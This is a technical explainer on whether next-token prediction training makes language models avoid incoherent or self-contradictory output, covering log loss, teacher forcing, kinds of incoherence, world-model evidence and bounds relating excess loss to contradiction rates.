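# Does Next-Token Prediction Suppress Incoherent Output in Language Models?

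## Next-token training, sampling and the kinds of incoherence

A large language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. Developers train it on a very large collection of existing text, and it then writes by choosing a continuation one small piece at a time. The systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin with this kind of training.

One argument holds that next-token training itself discourages incoherent output. Most human writing is coherent, so a model that gives high probability to a continuation that clashes with the preceding text will usually be wrong, and training will correct it. On this view, the model learns coherence by learning to predict text, and it doesn't have to be added afterwards. Whether this is right depends largely on what incoherence means and which part of the process, such as training or sampling, the claim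 is about.

### One sentence through training

A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a piece of whitespace. The sentence "The key was under the mat." might split into seven tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. At every position, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. These probabilities are the next-token distribution.

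Training compares each distribution with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the log loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token, averaged over the text. In symbols,

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where N is the number of predictions and xᵢ is the token at position i. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Sebastian Raschka, who writes teaching material on language models, gives two values that convey the scale: a probability of 0.5 for the right token costs about 0.693, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.605. With invented but plausible probabilities, the sentence about the key might fare like this:

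| Text so far | Token that came next | Probability | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | key | 0.01 | 4.605 |
| The key | was | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| The key was | under | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| The key was under | the | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| The key was under the | mat | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| The key was under the mat | . | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The six losses add up to about 11.07, an average of 1.84. Multiplying the six probabilities gives one in 64,000, whose negative logarithm is also about 11.07. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as raising the probability of the whole text. After each batch of text, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the tokens that occurred become more probable in similar contexts. Since the probabilities at each position must add up to one, raising the probability of the right token lowers the combined probability of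 the others.

Suppose that after "The key was under the" the model gives "rug" a probability of 0.40 and "mat", the actual next word, only 0.25. The loss at this position is 1.386 nats, and training moves to the next position with "mat" in the context, not "rug". In this method, called teacher forcing, the model always predicts from the real preceding text and never from its own output. Because the whole text exists in advance, the computer can score every position in one pass, using a mask to hide later tokens from earlier predictions. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) describes teacher forcing as the implicit standard for language models built on the transformer, the dominant neural-network design.

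### From prediction to writing

Generation uses the same probabilities in a loop. Given "The key was under the", the model computes its distribution and the program draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, a step called sampling. It will draw "rug" four times in ten. When it does, the program appends "rug" to the text, and the model computes a new distribution for the token after "The key was under the rug". *Thinking into the Future* (2026) points to the resulting discrepancy between training, where the context consists of real tokens, and generation, where it fills up with tokens that the model produced. The basic loop never deletes "rug", although a later sentence can correct it.

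The rule for choosing tokens is separate from the model. A program can take the most probable token every time, or it can use truncated sampling, which removes low-probability tokens or reduces their probabilities before drawing one. Two programs can therefore produce quite different text from the same parameters.

Most people also never use a base model, which has had only next-token training. Post-training is everything that comes after. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three stages of base training, followed by supervised finetuning on example responses, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a reward. Base training uses far more data than post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026),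 the base model, with 7 billion parameters, first learned from 6 trillion tokens of text. The version for step-by-step reasoning then learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, and from about 200,000 preference pairs, before its reinforcement learning.

The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not sharp, because supervised finetuning normally keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text, sometimes leaving the user's prompt out of the average, as Raschka notes. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning differ more from pretraining, since they compare or reward whole responses. A chatbot may stay on topic and keep its facts straight because of either phase, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about the effect of next-token prediction alone.

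### Four failures

People use "incoherent" for several largely unrelated failures. The crudest is degenerate text, output that has stopped making sense as language. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) includes nonsense, excessive repetition and endless loops in this category. "The key was under the mat the mat the mat the mat" is degenerate, though it contradicts nothing. Such text can be very probable under the model that produced it. The same paper found surprisingly low perplexity (the exponential of the average log loss) in the degenerate stretches. In the experiments of *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), 6.8% of all generations contained degenerate text, with 1.9% for DeepSeek's models and 10.3% for the Qwen family. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that loops became less severe as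 models grew and instruction data improved, but returned in models that reason at length before answering.

A text can contradict itself even when every sentence is fluent. This happens when one of its statements cannot be true together with an earlier one. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a story written by a model: a hospital receptionist reads the name Michael Johnson in a patient's file, and the patient's identity card then shows the name Robert Wilson. These statements conflict whether or not either matches the real world. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey of model errors, likewise defines logical inconsistency as a conflict between propositions in a response, regardless of their factual accuracy.

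Some researchers define this category more broadly than others. Li and colleagues list 19 types of consistency error, including shifts of tone and style. In one of their examples, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. No sentence in that passage contradicts another, so a reader can spot the error only by knowing that iPhones came later. The broad definition is reasonable for fiction, but it yields higher counts than counting only self-contradictions would.

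Separate samples disagree when the same model, given the same prompt twice, produces two texts that cannot both be true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the right date is in autumn. Each answer was coherent on its own. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) uses the word "confabulation" for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

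"Self-contradiction" can refer to disagreement between two samples from a model as well as to contradiction within one text. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, reported "self-contradictions" in 17.7% of the sentences that ChatGPT produced. Their method took a sentence from a generated description and had the model write a new one about the same fact from the same preceding text. In one case, the original sentence said the researcher William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, and the new sentence gave 1960. A reader of the original description would have seen only 1955, so the 17.7% figure is weak evidence of how often a single text contradicts itself.

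When a model continues a text that already contains "1955", that date is part of the context for every later token, but a new sample starts without it. If the model gives each of the two years a probability of one half, about half of all pairs of samples will disagree, even though each sample may keep to the year it first gave. Inconsistency can also occur across different prompts. *It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, a 2026 position paper, argues that many failures are hard to detect without comparing a model's responses across inputs, while the usual methods specify and evaluate each output by itself.

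Falsehood, finally, is a mismatch between a statement and the world. It overlaps with hallucination, which here means a plausible statement that is false or unsupported, whether or not it fits the surrounding text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as a conflict with the training data or the input. Under that definition, a false statement may not be a hallucination, and a true one may be. In one of the paper's examples, a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 that answer is false, but it agrees with the training data. In another, a model receives a document that places the 2024 games in Cape Town and, asked what the document states, answers Paris. Paris did host the games, but the answer conflicts with the document.

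Some of these failures imply others. If two samples about a real person contradict each other, at least one must be false. Mündler and colleagues found that both were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs. But a false statement need not contradict anything else the model writes.

### Cases that strain the definitions

Suppose that the key is in the drawer, but a text says throughout that it is under the mat. The text is false but doesn't contradict itself, and if the model learned the error from its training data, ten fresh samples may all repeat it. Finding such a consistent error requires checking the text against the facts.

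A debate transcript can be coherent even when one speaker asserts that the key was under the mat and the other denies it, because each claim belongs to a named speaker. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for contradictions in model answers. Two claims contradict each other if they concern the same object, quantity or conclusion under the same conditions, cannot both be true, and are both still asserted in the answer, with neither withdrawn or offered as a mere alternative. The test does not count claims from distinct viewpoints or hedged guesses as contradictions. It was written for short answers about images, but the same reasoning applies to the debate transcript, which would contradict itself only if, say, the record gave two different names for the winner. A model that predicts debate transcripts well must predict that a denial will often soon follow an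 assertion, so coherence cannot simply mean agreement with the previous statement.

A plot twist openly revises an earlier fact, as when the key under the mat turns out to be a copy and the original was in the drawer all along. The story withdraws the old claim, so the condition about withdrawal excuses the contradiction. But a single sentence can determine whether that condition applies. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) describes a fairy tale in which a dragon begins a year-long sleep, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. A model's summary left out the waking, so the dragon in the summary was still asleep when he chased the prince.

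The unreliable narrator is the hardest of these cases, because one voice makes both claims and may never take either back. For example, the narrator swears that the key was under the mat and later lets slip that it was in his pocket. Sclar and colleagues build on the philosopher David Lewis's account of truth in fiction. They consider the propositions that are true in the world of the story, and call one of them a continuity error if the rest imply its negation. It can be true in the story that a character made a claim even though the claim is false, so a bluff is not an error. The same reasoning covers a narrator whom the reader has grounds to distrust. But Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson has his old war wound in different places in different stories, and Lewis treated that as a real contradiction. If a text offers no grounds for either reading, readers can't use the definition to tell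 an unreliable narrator from a writer who lost track.

These cases are also a reason to be cautious about automatic counts. Sclar and colleagues tried a program that compares every pair of sentences and flags those that contradict each other. It scored 0.04 at locating the actual error, compared with 0.68 for human readers, largely because it flagged sentences that looked contradictory in isolation but were compatible in context. Larger models used as judges do better, but they still have difficulty with contradiction. Wang and colleagues compared one such judge, Hy3, with human labels on 2,500 responses. About 84% of the repetitions it flagged were real, but only about 49% of the contradictions it flagged were.

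### Three readings of "inherently suppresses"

The claim that next-token prediction inherently suppresses incoherence might be about the ideal optimum, meaning that a model with the lowest possible log loss would write no incoherent text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a perfect next-token predictor, sampled one token at a time, draws from the distribution of its training data. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on whether those data contain incoherent text. Nobody has such a model, and Kalai and colleagues remark that matching the training distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data.

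The phrase might instead mean that training tends to make a model produce less incoherence than it otherwise would. That claim needs a baseline, such as the same model earlier in its training, and an estimate of how large the reduction is. The size matters to anyone who relies on the output, because such a tendency could remove one contradiction in ten or all but one in a million.

The phrase could also mean a guarantee that the model's output is free of incoherence. That guarantee would have to hold even though the model is imperfect, its tokens are chosen by a sampling rule, and its own earlier tokens become part of the context. One genuine contradiction would disprove the guarantee, though many could still be consistent with a tendency to suppress incoherence.

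The answer depends on whether the question is about the optimum of next-token training, its tendency or what it guarantees, and it can also depend on the kind of incoherence. Next-token training conditions every prediction on the text before it. When a model contradicts itself, that text already contains the earlier of the two conflicting statements. When two samples disagree, the text before a prediction in one does not include the other, and when a model states a falsehood, the text may not include the fact that makes it false.

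## The argument that prediction penalises inconsistent continuations

The argument that next-token training discourages self-contradiction has four premises:

1. Real text is mostly self-consistent.
2. Log loss rewards a model for matching real text.
3. A model can predict a consistent continuation only by tracking what the text has already said.
4. What a model learns in training carries over to the text it generates.

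Together, these premises imply that a model with a low enough loss will mostly write consistent text. Counting contradictions in long outputs tests that conclusion directly, while other evidence bears on individual premises. The claim about log loss is mathematical, so it needs no experiment. The claim about real text depends on the corpus, and it is weaker when documents contradict one another or when someone plants misleading text among them. Researchers have tested the claim about tracking by checking whether models internally represent the state of a game or a story. The step from training to generation is the least secure, because a model generating text conditions on its own output, so small errors might compound.

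### Who has made the argument

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this argument in March 2023. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means "that you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He reasoned that the statistics of human writing come from people who have thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a model that compresses those statistics well has to capture something about the people too. He made a similar point in a talk the next month, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), where he described accurate prediction as the way to "operationalize" understanding, which roughly means making it measurable. The talk also relies on an analogy between artificial and biological neurons, which the argument about contradictions doesn't need.

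Sutskever did not infer that such models would be reliable. When Patel asked what would best explain it if language models had created little economic value by 2030, Sutskever thought this outcome unlikely but chose poor reliability as the explanation, because people would still have to check every answer.

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that if a model's loss on unseen text kept falling, the model would in the limit have to learn every pattern that language represents, including common-sense reasoning. *Simulators* leaves open whether current methods can reach that limit. It also states that the patterns need not be coherent. Log loss can just as easily train a model to predict incoherent or irrational behaviour if the data contain it, and janus describes the result as optimised to be realistic rather than correct.

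*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) ties the argument most closely to consistency. Most documents have a writer with particular beliefs and goals, and the text so far is evidence about them. A model that predicts the rest of the document well must therefore infer, at least roughly, who is writing. Andreas imagines a text that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To continue it plausibly, a model must predict what else someone with this belief would believe, even though the belief is false and rare in the training data. Training therefore pushes the model towards agreement with the writer, and only indirectly towards the truth.

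Andreas also points out that the model starts without a commitment to any set of beliefs, so the argument gives no reason to expect two separate samples to agree. The argument assumes that real text is consistent, but Andreas claims only that web documents are coherent "mostly, locally", and says that the web as a whole is not.

### Anna's brother

Suppose a story says early on that Anna's brother is Tom. Nine hundred tokens later the text reads "her brother", and the next token is "Tom". A model that ignores the earlier line has to spread its probability over all the plausible continuations, including many other names. If it gives "Tom" 2%, its loss at this position is −ln 0.02, or 3.91 nats. If a model that uses the earlier line gives "Tom" 98%, its loss is only 0.02 nats.

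Tracking lowers the loss at this one position by 3.89 nats. As training makes "Tom" more probable in contexts like this one, "Peter" and "Michael", which would contradict the story, lose probability. But the training signal doesn't mark them as contradictions, and a harmless continuation such as "smiled" loses probability in the same way because it also did not occur. The model gets better at avoiding contradictions only because they are among the many continuations that real authors rarely write.

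The word "only" in the third premise is too strong. Suppose that, in the example, Tom is the man the story names most often. A model that favours recently seen names might give "Tom" 60%, for a loss of 0.51 nats. This shortcut achieves 3.40 nats of the 3.89-nat reduction in loss, leaving 0.49 nats to be gained by connecting "her brother" with the line that says who he is. The shortcut fails when a story has two prominent men, so training still provides some incentive to learn the relation, but a weaker one than the full 3.89 nats would provide.

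### Where the loss is lowest

To see what log loss favours overall, let P be the true distribution of the next token in a given context and Q the model's distribution. The average loss in that context splits into two parts:

−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The first term on the right is the entropy of P, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q, which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. This second term is the excess loss, the only part that training can reduce.

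In the Anna example, treat the next token as either "Tom" or something else, and suppose that real stories continue with "Tom" 98% of the time.

| Model | Probability of "Tom" | Average loss (nats) | Entropy | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the earlier line | 0.98 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Ignores it | 0.02 | 3.834 | 0.098 | 3.736 |

The tracking model's average loss is 0.098 nats rather than 0.02 because 2% of the stories continue differently, and its loss on each of those is 3.91 nats. No model can achieve a lower average loss.

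A common complaint is that predicting one token at a time is too local a task to produce a coherent document. The chain rule of probability, which the sentence about the key already illustrated, answers part of it:

P(x₁ … x_N) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_N | x₁ … x_N₋₁).

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the KL divergence between the two distributions over whole documents equals the sum of the expected excess losses at each position, with real text as the context. If the excess loss is zero at every position, a model that predicts one token at a time matches the distribution of whole documents exactly, including any dependence between the first page and the last.

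But a model that minimises the loss also reproduces the contradictions in its data. Suppose that in one story in a thousand the author forgets that the brother is called Tom and writes "her brother Peter". The loss is then lowest when the model gives "Peter" a probability of exactly 0.001. A model that gives it 0.0001 has an average excess loss of about 0.0014 nats at this position, and one that gives it zero has an infinite loss the first time "Peter" appears there. Log loss thus penalises a model, if only slightly, for being more consistent than its data. If 3% of the documents in a corpus contradict themselves, so will 3% of the documents sampled from a perfect model of that corpus.

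Andreas built a small example of this. He imagined an encyclopedia with three equally common types of author. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes both sets, even where they conflict. Each article lists ten propositions from a single author, whose type is not labelled. He trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 of these articles and sampled new ones. Of the new articles, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author and 36% fitted only an author who believes both sets.

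A linear classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, so the network had evidently inferred the type from the text. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A articles, 89% of the output was A-type. As the argument predicts, the model mostly kept to one point of view within an article, even though the corpus had no overall consistency. It also produced incoherent articles about as often as they occurred in the corpus. Once an article has mixed the two sets, the best prediction is that it will go on mixing them, because only one type of author does that. Real authors don't write lists of random facts, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but is little evidence of how strong it is in ordinary prose.

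### A guarantee that does not depend on length

Real models never reach the optimum, and their small errors might add up as a text gets longer. Older analyses of imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, seemed to support this concern. In the worst case, the number of recordings needed grew with the square of the number of steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that training with log loss can avoid this problem. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) states the result for text.

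Let Π be the set of models that training could produce, |Π| the number of models in it, and n the number of independently drawn training documents. Assume that Π contains the true distribution and that training finds the member of Π with the lowest loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

D is the Hellinger distance between the distributions of the model's documents and real documents. Its square is the sum, over all possible documents, of (√P − √Q)², where P and Q are the document's probabilities under the two distributions. D is zero when the distributions are identical and can't exceed √2. For any measure of quality that runs from 0 to 1, the model's average score is at most D below that of real text. Neither formula includes document length.

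Rohatgi and colleagues name text coherence as one quality that such a score could measure. For example, the score could be 1 for a document that never contradicts itself and 0 for any other. If 3% of real documents contradict themselves and D is 0.01, then at most 4% of the model's documents will. Real novels presumably contradict themselves more often than real news items do, but for both, the model's rate can exceed the real rate by at most one percentage point. Since D shrinks with the square root of n, halving it takes about four times as many documents.

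Teacher forcing can provide guarantees about text that a model writes alone. The reason is easiest to see when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation. Until the learner first disagrees with the expert, the two are in identical situations. The chance that the learner goes wrong somewhere on its own path therefore equals the chance that it disagrees with the expert somewhere along the expert's path, which training on the expert's path controls. The proof for text is more involved because text usually has several acceptable continuations, but it also compares whole sequences rather than adding up separate mistakes.

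If Π does not contain the true distribution (misspecification), the guarantee fails and quality can fall with length. Even when Π does contain it, the guarantee can still depend on length through the size of Π. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so the size of Π need not grow with length, but it will grow if longer texts require more complicated models.

Foster and colleagues encountered this in a test where a network had to close a sequence of open brackets of three kinds in the correct order. The task is a simple test of consistency because every closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. The learner had the same architecture as the expert, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the expert, but its performance still got worse as the sequences got longer. This is probably because longer sequences needed a more complex expert, and a proxy for complexity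 based on the size of the network's weights rose with length. Length made little difference in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where longer episodes mostly repeat the same kind of behaviour.

The bound is also far too loose to give a useful number for a large language model. For a model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each, trained on 6 trillion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens, counting every possible setting of the parameters makes log |Π| about 78 billion nats, while n is 6 billion. The formula then allows D² to be as large as 26, although D² can never exceed 2. A finer way of measuring Π would give a tighter bound. The theorem does show that, when its assumptions hold, next-token training has no built-in penalty for length, so it is wrong to argue that errors must always accumulate.

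### Do models keep track?

Some of the clearest evidence for tracking comes from the board game Othello. Each move flips some of the opponent's discs, so whether the next move is legal depends on the combined effect of all the moves before it. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reports that Othello-GPT, a model trained on sequences of moves, keeps an internal representation of the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, and that its moves could be controlled by adding vectors to its internal state.

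That last result matters most for the argument, because a record of the board can't make the moves more consistent unless it affects them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy without supervision, so the finding doesn't depend on one architecture. However, Othello is a favourable case because every move depends on the board, whereas most words in a story don't depend on who Anna's brother is.

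For ordinary language, Andreas reviews a 2021 study he conducted with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye. They applied two pretrained models, BART and T5, to text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. Linear classifiers could read the objects' states from the models' internal representations with up to 97% accuracy, sometimes including facts that the text implied but never stated. After the researchers edited the representation of a beaker to mark it as empty, the models never generated an instruction to pour it out. This is close to what the third premise requires, since the tracked state rules out a continuation that conflicts with it.

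Tracking of this kind is far from complete. Andreas cites other researchers who found that models had particular trouble with negation, and with working out which expressions refer to the same thing when distracting material stood in between. His opening example is a sample from one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then says two sentences later that her mother always made it for her when she was a child. Both statements were well within the model's context, so distance can't explain the failure.

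Evidence also suggests that models compute some things well before using them. In a transformer, the internal computation at one token feeds into the predictions of all later tokens, and training also adjusts it to improve those predictions. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude plans its rhymes. Internal features for candidate rhyme words, such as words that rhyme with "habit", were active before the model wrote the line that would end with one of them. Altering these features changed the model's behaviour. A model that could not plan ahead would often begin a line, an explanation or a plot that it had no good way to finish.

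Another Anthropic study, which Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, looked at how Claude predicts line breaks in text. The model represents quantities such as the number of characters so far in a line as positions along curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by, in effect, rotating the curves. Alexander argues that the task that shaped a system doesn't describe the mechanism inside it. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction even though a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction. This answers the objection that a next-token predictor can contain only shallow word statistics, but it doesn't show that the model tracks any particular fact in a story. Claude has also been through post-training, so neither study isolates the effect of prediction.

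Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, come closer to isolating it. They measured how the loss on real English text changes as a model sees more of the preceding text. If models used only the last few sentences, the loss would soon level off. On a large collection of web pages, it kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, more than twice the distance in the Anna example. Results from three of the four models agreed almost perfectly at contexts beyond 1,000 characters. The researchers had trained the fourth themselves, without post-training and on at least a hundred times less data. Its loss was higher and it could handle only shorter contexts, but the pattern was similar. In poetry, however, the loss appeared to level off.

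As the context grew, the model could predict a larger share of tokens with near certainty. This accounted for about half of the fall in average uncertainty, and the rest came from a general shift across the other tokens. The near-certain tokens would include a "Tom" at 98%, but also the end of a phrase that the page has repeated several times. Scheibner and colleagues also consider whether the loss falls because a longer context lets a model identify general properties of a text more precisely, which makes all of its words easier to predict. This could explain the whole effect only if very little uncertainty remained once those properties were known, less than half a bit per character, but it could still explain some of it. A model that has identified a family story by a certain kind of author will predict words like "brother" better and may still mix up whose brother Tom is.

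The same researchers tracked the loss while training their own model. At short contexts it soon came close to its final value, but at long contexts it improved much more slowly. A model therefore probably learns to stay consistent with the previous sentence well before it learns to stay consistent with a line 900 tokens back.

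## What low training loss does not guarantee

A real model always has some excess loss, and the amount determines how inconsistent its output can be. A short calculation gives the worst case.

### From excess loss to contradictions

Suppose real documents never contradict themselves. A model generates documents by plain sampling, without truncation, and a fraction q of them contradict themselves. Let K be the model's excess loss summed over a document, which equals the KL divergence from the distribution of real documents to the model's distribution.

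Now sort every possible document into one of two piles, consistent and contradictory. All real documents land in the first pile. Of the model's documents, a share of 1 − q lands in the first pile and q in the second. The KL divergence between these two much simpler distributions is

1 × ln [1/(1 − q)] + 0 = ln [1/(1 − q)].

Sorting discards information, and discarding information can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions, a fact that information theorists call the data-processing inequality. K is therefore at least ln [1/(1 − q)], which rearranges to

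q ≤ 1 − exp(−K).

| Excess loss per document, K (nats) | Average per token over 1,000 tokens | Average per token over 10,000 tokens | Highest possible share of contradictory documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 63% |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 99.995% |

The bound holds whatever the model's architecture and however it learned. If K is 0.01, at most one document in a hundred contains a contradiction. But K is a sum over tokens, so if the average excess loss per token stays the same, a document ten times as long has ten times the K. At 0.0001 nats per token, the bound allows contradictions in up to 9.5% of documents of 1,000 tokens, 63% of documents of 10,000 tokens, and nearly all documents of 100,000 tokens.

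Rohatgi and colleagues' guarantee avoids this dependence on length because it starts from the number of training documents. The calculation here starts from the average loss per token, which developers usually report, and we have to multiply that by a document's length to get a result for the whole document.

The inequality also gives the smallest penalty that a model can incur for contradicting itself. A model that contradicts itself in half of its documents must have an excess loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per document. In a 1,000-token document, that is less than 0.0007 nats per token. Ignoring the earlier line in the story about Anna and Tom added about 3.7 nats to the loss at a single position, but the penalty doesn't have to be that large.

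Accounting for contradictions in real text raises the maximum only a little. If 3% of real documents contradict themselves and K is 1, the same two-pile calculation shows that at most about 69% of the model's documents can do so, compared with 63% before.

### Bad text at a small cost

The bound covers every conceivable model, and it is easy to construct models that reach it. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) describe one for images in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, crediting the argument to earlier work by van den Oord and Joni Dambre. The equivalent for text combines a perfect model with a source of pure noise. Each document comes from the perfect model with probability 0.01 and from the noise with probability 0.99.

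The combined model gives any real document at least 0.01 times the probability that the perfect model gives it, so its loss on the document is higher by at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. For a 1,000-token document, that is at most about 0.0046 nats per token, yet 99% of what the combined model writes is noise. The bound for K = ln 100 is also 99%, so the total excess loss alone cannot give a stricter bound.

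The example applies mainly to a model that generates without a prompt. Theis and colleagues point out that such a mixture can still work very well once it has real data to condition on. Suppose the noise picks each token uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, which gives a loss of 10.8 nats per token, while the perfect model averages 3 nats on real text. Two tokens of a real prompt typically shift the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of the noise to about 60,000 to 1 against it. Nearly all of the 4.6 nats of extra loss therefore falls on the first few tokens of a document, and a user who typed even a short question would almost always get good text.

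A prompt gives no such protection against a model that can break down in the middle of a document. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that writes perfectly at first but has a small chance at each token of switching permanently to random words. If that chance is one in a thousand, 63% of its 1,000-token documents will include the switch. Its excess loss is about 1 nat per document, or 0.001 per token, which again puts it at the limit of the bound. Real text never makes the switch, so under teacher forcing the model almost never has to predict from a context of random words. The excess loss reflects only the thousandth of probability that the model fails to give to sensible words at each step.

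A developer would be unlikely to train anything like either model. A more realistic model predicts everything perfectly except when the text depends on an earlier fact, which happens once every 200 tokens. It then gives 95% probability to the right continuation and 5% to continuations that contradict the fact. The excess loss is −ln 0.95, or 0.051 nats, each time, which averages 0.00026 nats per token.

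A document of 10,000 tokens has 50 such occasions. If the model is right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all 50 right is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so it contradicts itself at least once in about 92% of these documents. A model with 99.9% accuracy would do so in about 5%. The two models' losses differ by 0.00025 nats per token, roughly a seven-thousandth of the average loss in the sentence about the key.

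Errors may cluster in certain documents instead of occurring independently, which changes the result a great deal. Suppose a second model also averages 95% accuracy, but is perfect in nine documents out of ten and only 50% accurate in the tenth. Its excess loss is 0.00035 nats per token, higher than the first model's, yet only about 10% of its documents contain a contradiction. A model with lower loss can therefore contradict itself far more often.

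### How few tokens depend on distant text

These examples assume that only a few tokens depend on earlier facts. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters using LongEval, a test in which a model has to find a number in a long list of records. Most of the expected answer is set phrases that are predictable from the question, and only the number requires the list. With two models and prompts of various lengths, perplexity on the number closely tracked the models' accuracy, while perplexity on the other words was almost unrelated to it.

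To find the important tokens in ordinary text, Fang and colleagues computed each token's probability twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only a short stretch of it. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats from the longer context, meaning their probability rose more than sevenfold. Most tokens gained less than 0.5 nats.

They then calculated perplexity only on tokens that gained a lot and that a strong model could predict well with the full text. Across models, this measure had a correlation of −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of tests on long documents, while ordinary perplexity had almost none. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes a similar pattern across several studies, where perplexity on short texts predicts performance on short tasks well, but the relation is much weaker for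 long ones. LongBench doesn't count contradictions in a model's own writing, but a model that can't find a fact in its context has little chance of staying consistent with it.

The share is even smaller under a stricter test. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 government reports of about 32,000 tokens each. It selected the tokens on which a reference model's loss was below 2 nats with the full text but rose by more than 2 nats when the model was given only about 4,000 nearby tokens. These made up 1.42% of all tokens. The median report had 330, but one had only 6 and another had more than 7,000.

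If a model's loss were half a nat higher on every one of those tokens, their probabilities would fall by about 40%, but its average loss over the whole text would rise by only 0.007 nats. The 1.42% figure is not an exact measure of how much consistency depends on distant text, because some of the tokens will be repeated phrases or headings rather than facts that a writer could contradict, and the method misses any dependence that the reference model failed to pick up.

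*What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) seems to suggest otherwise. It found that doubling the context lowered the loss on more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings. But that count includes improvements of any size, so it is compatible with large gains on only a few tokens. A longer context may mainly give the model a better idea of the topic and style, a possibility that Scheibner and colleagues also raised, and we would expect that to produce many small gains.

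Averaging the loss can hide a complete failure at a task. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for copying strings of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type copies longer and longer prefixes of one string with near certainty, then there are other long strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on them approaches zero.

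Experiments compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings get longer, changing a single token alters the model's computation less and less, so the model writes a zero at the end of both. This trend appeared in a small transformer trained only to copy and in Google's Gemma 3 4B, though the Gemma results were noisy. The loss from this single error becomes negligible when divided by the length of the string. The gradient, which the optimiser uses to adjust the parameters, shrinks for the same reason. Strings of zeros are an extreme case, but the loss from one wrong name in a story, even an important one, is also divided by the story's length.

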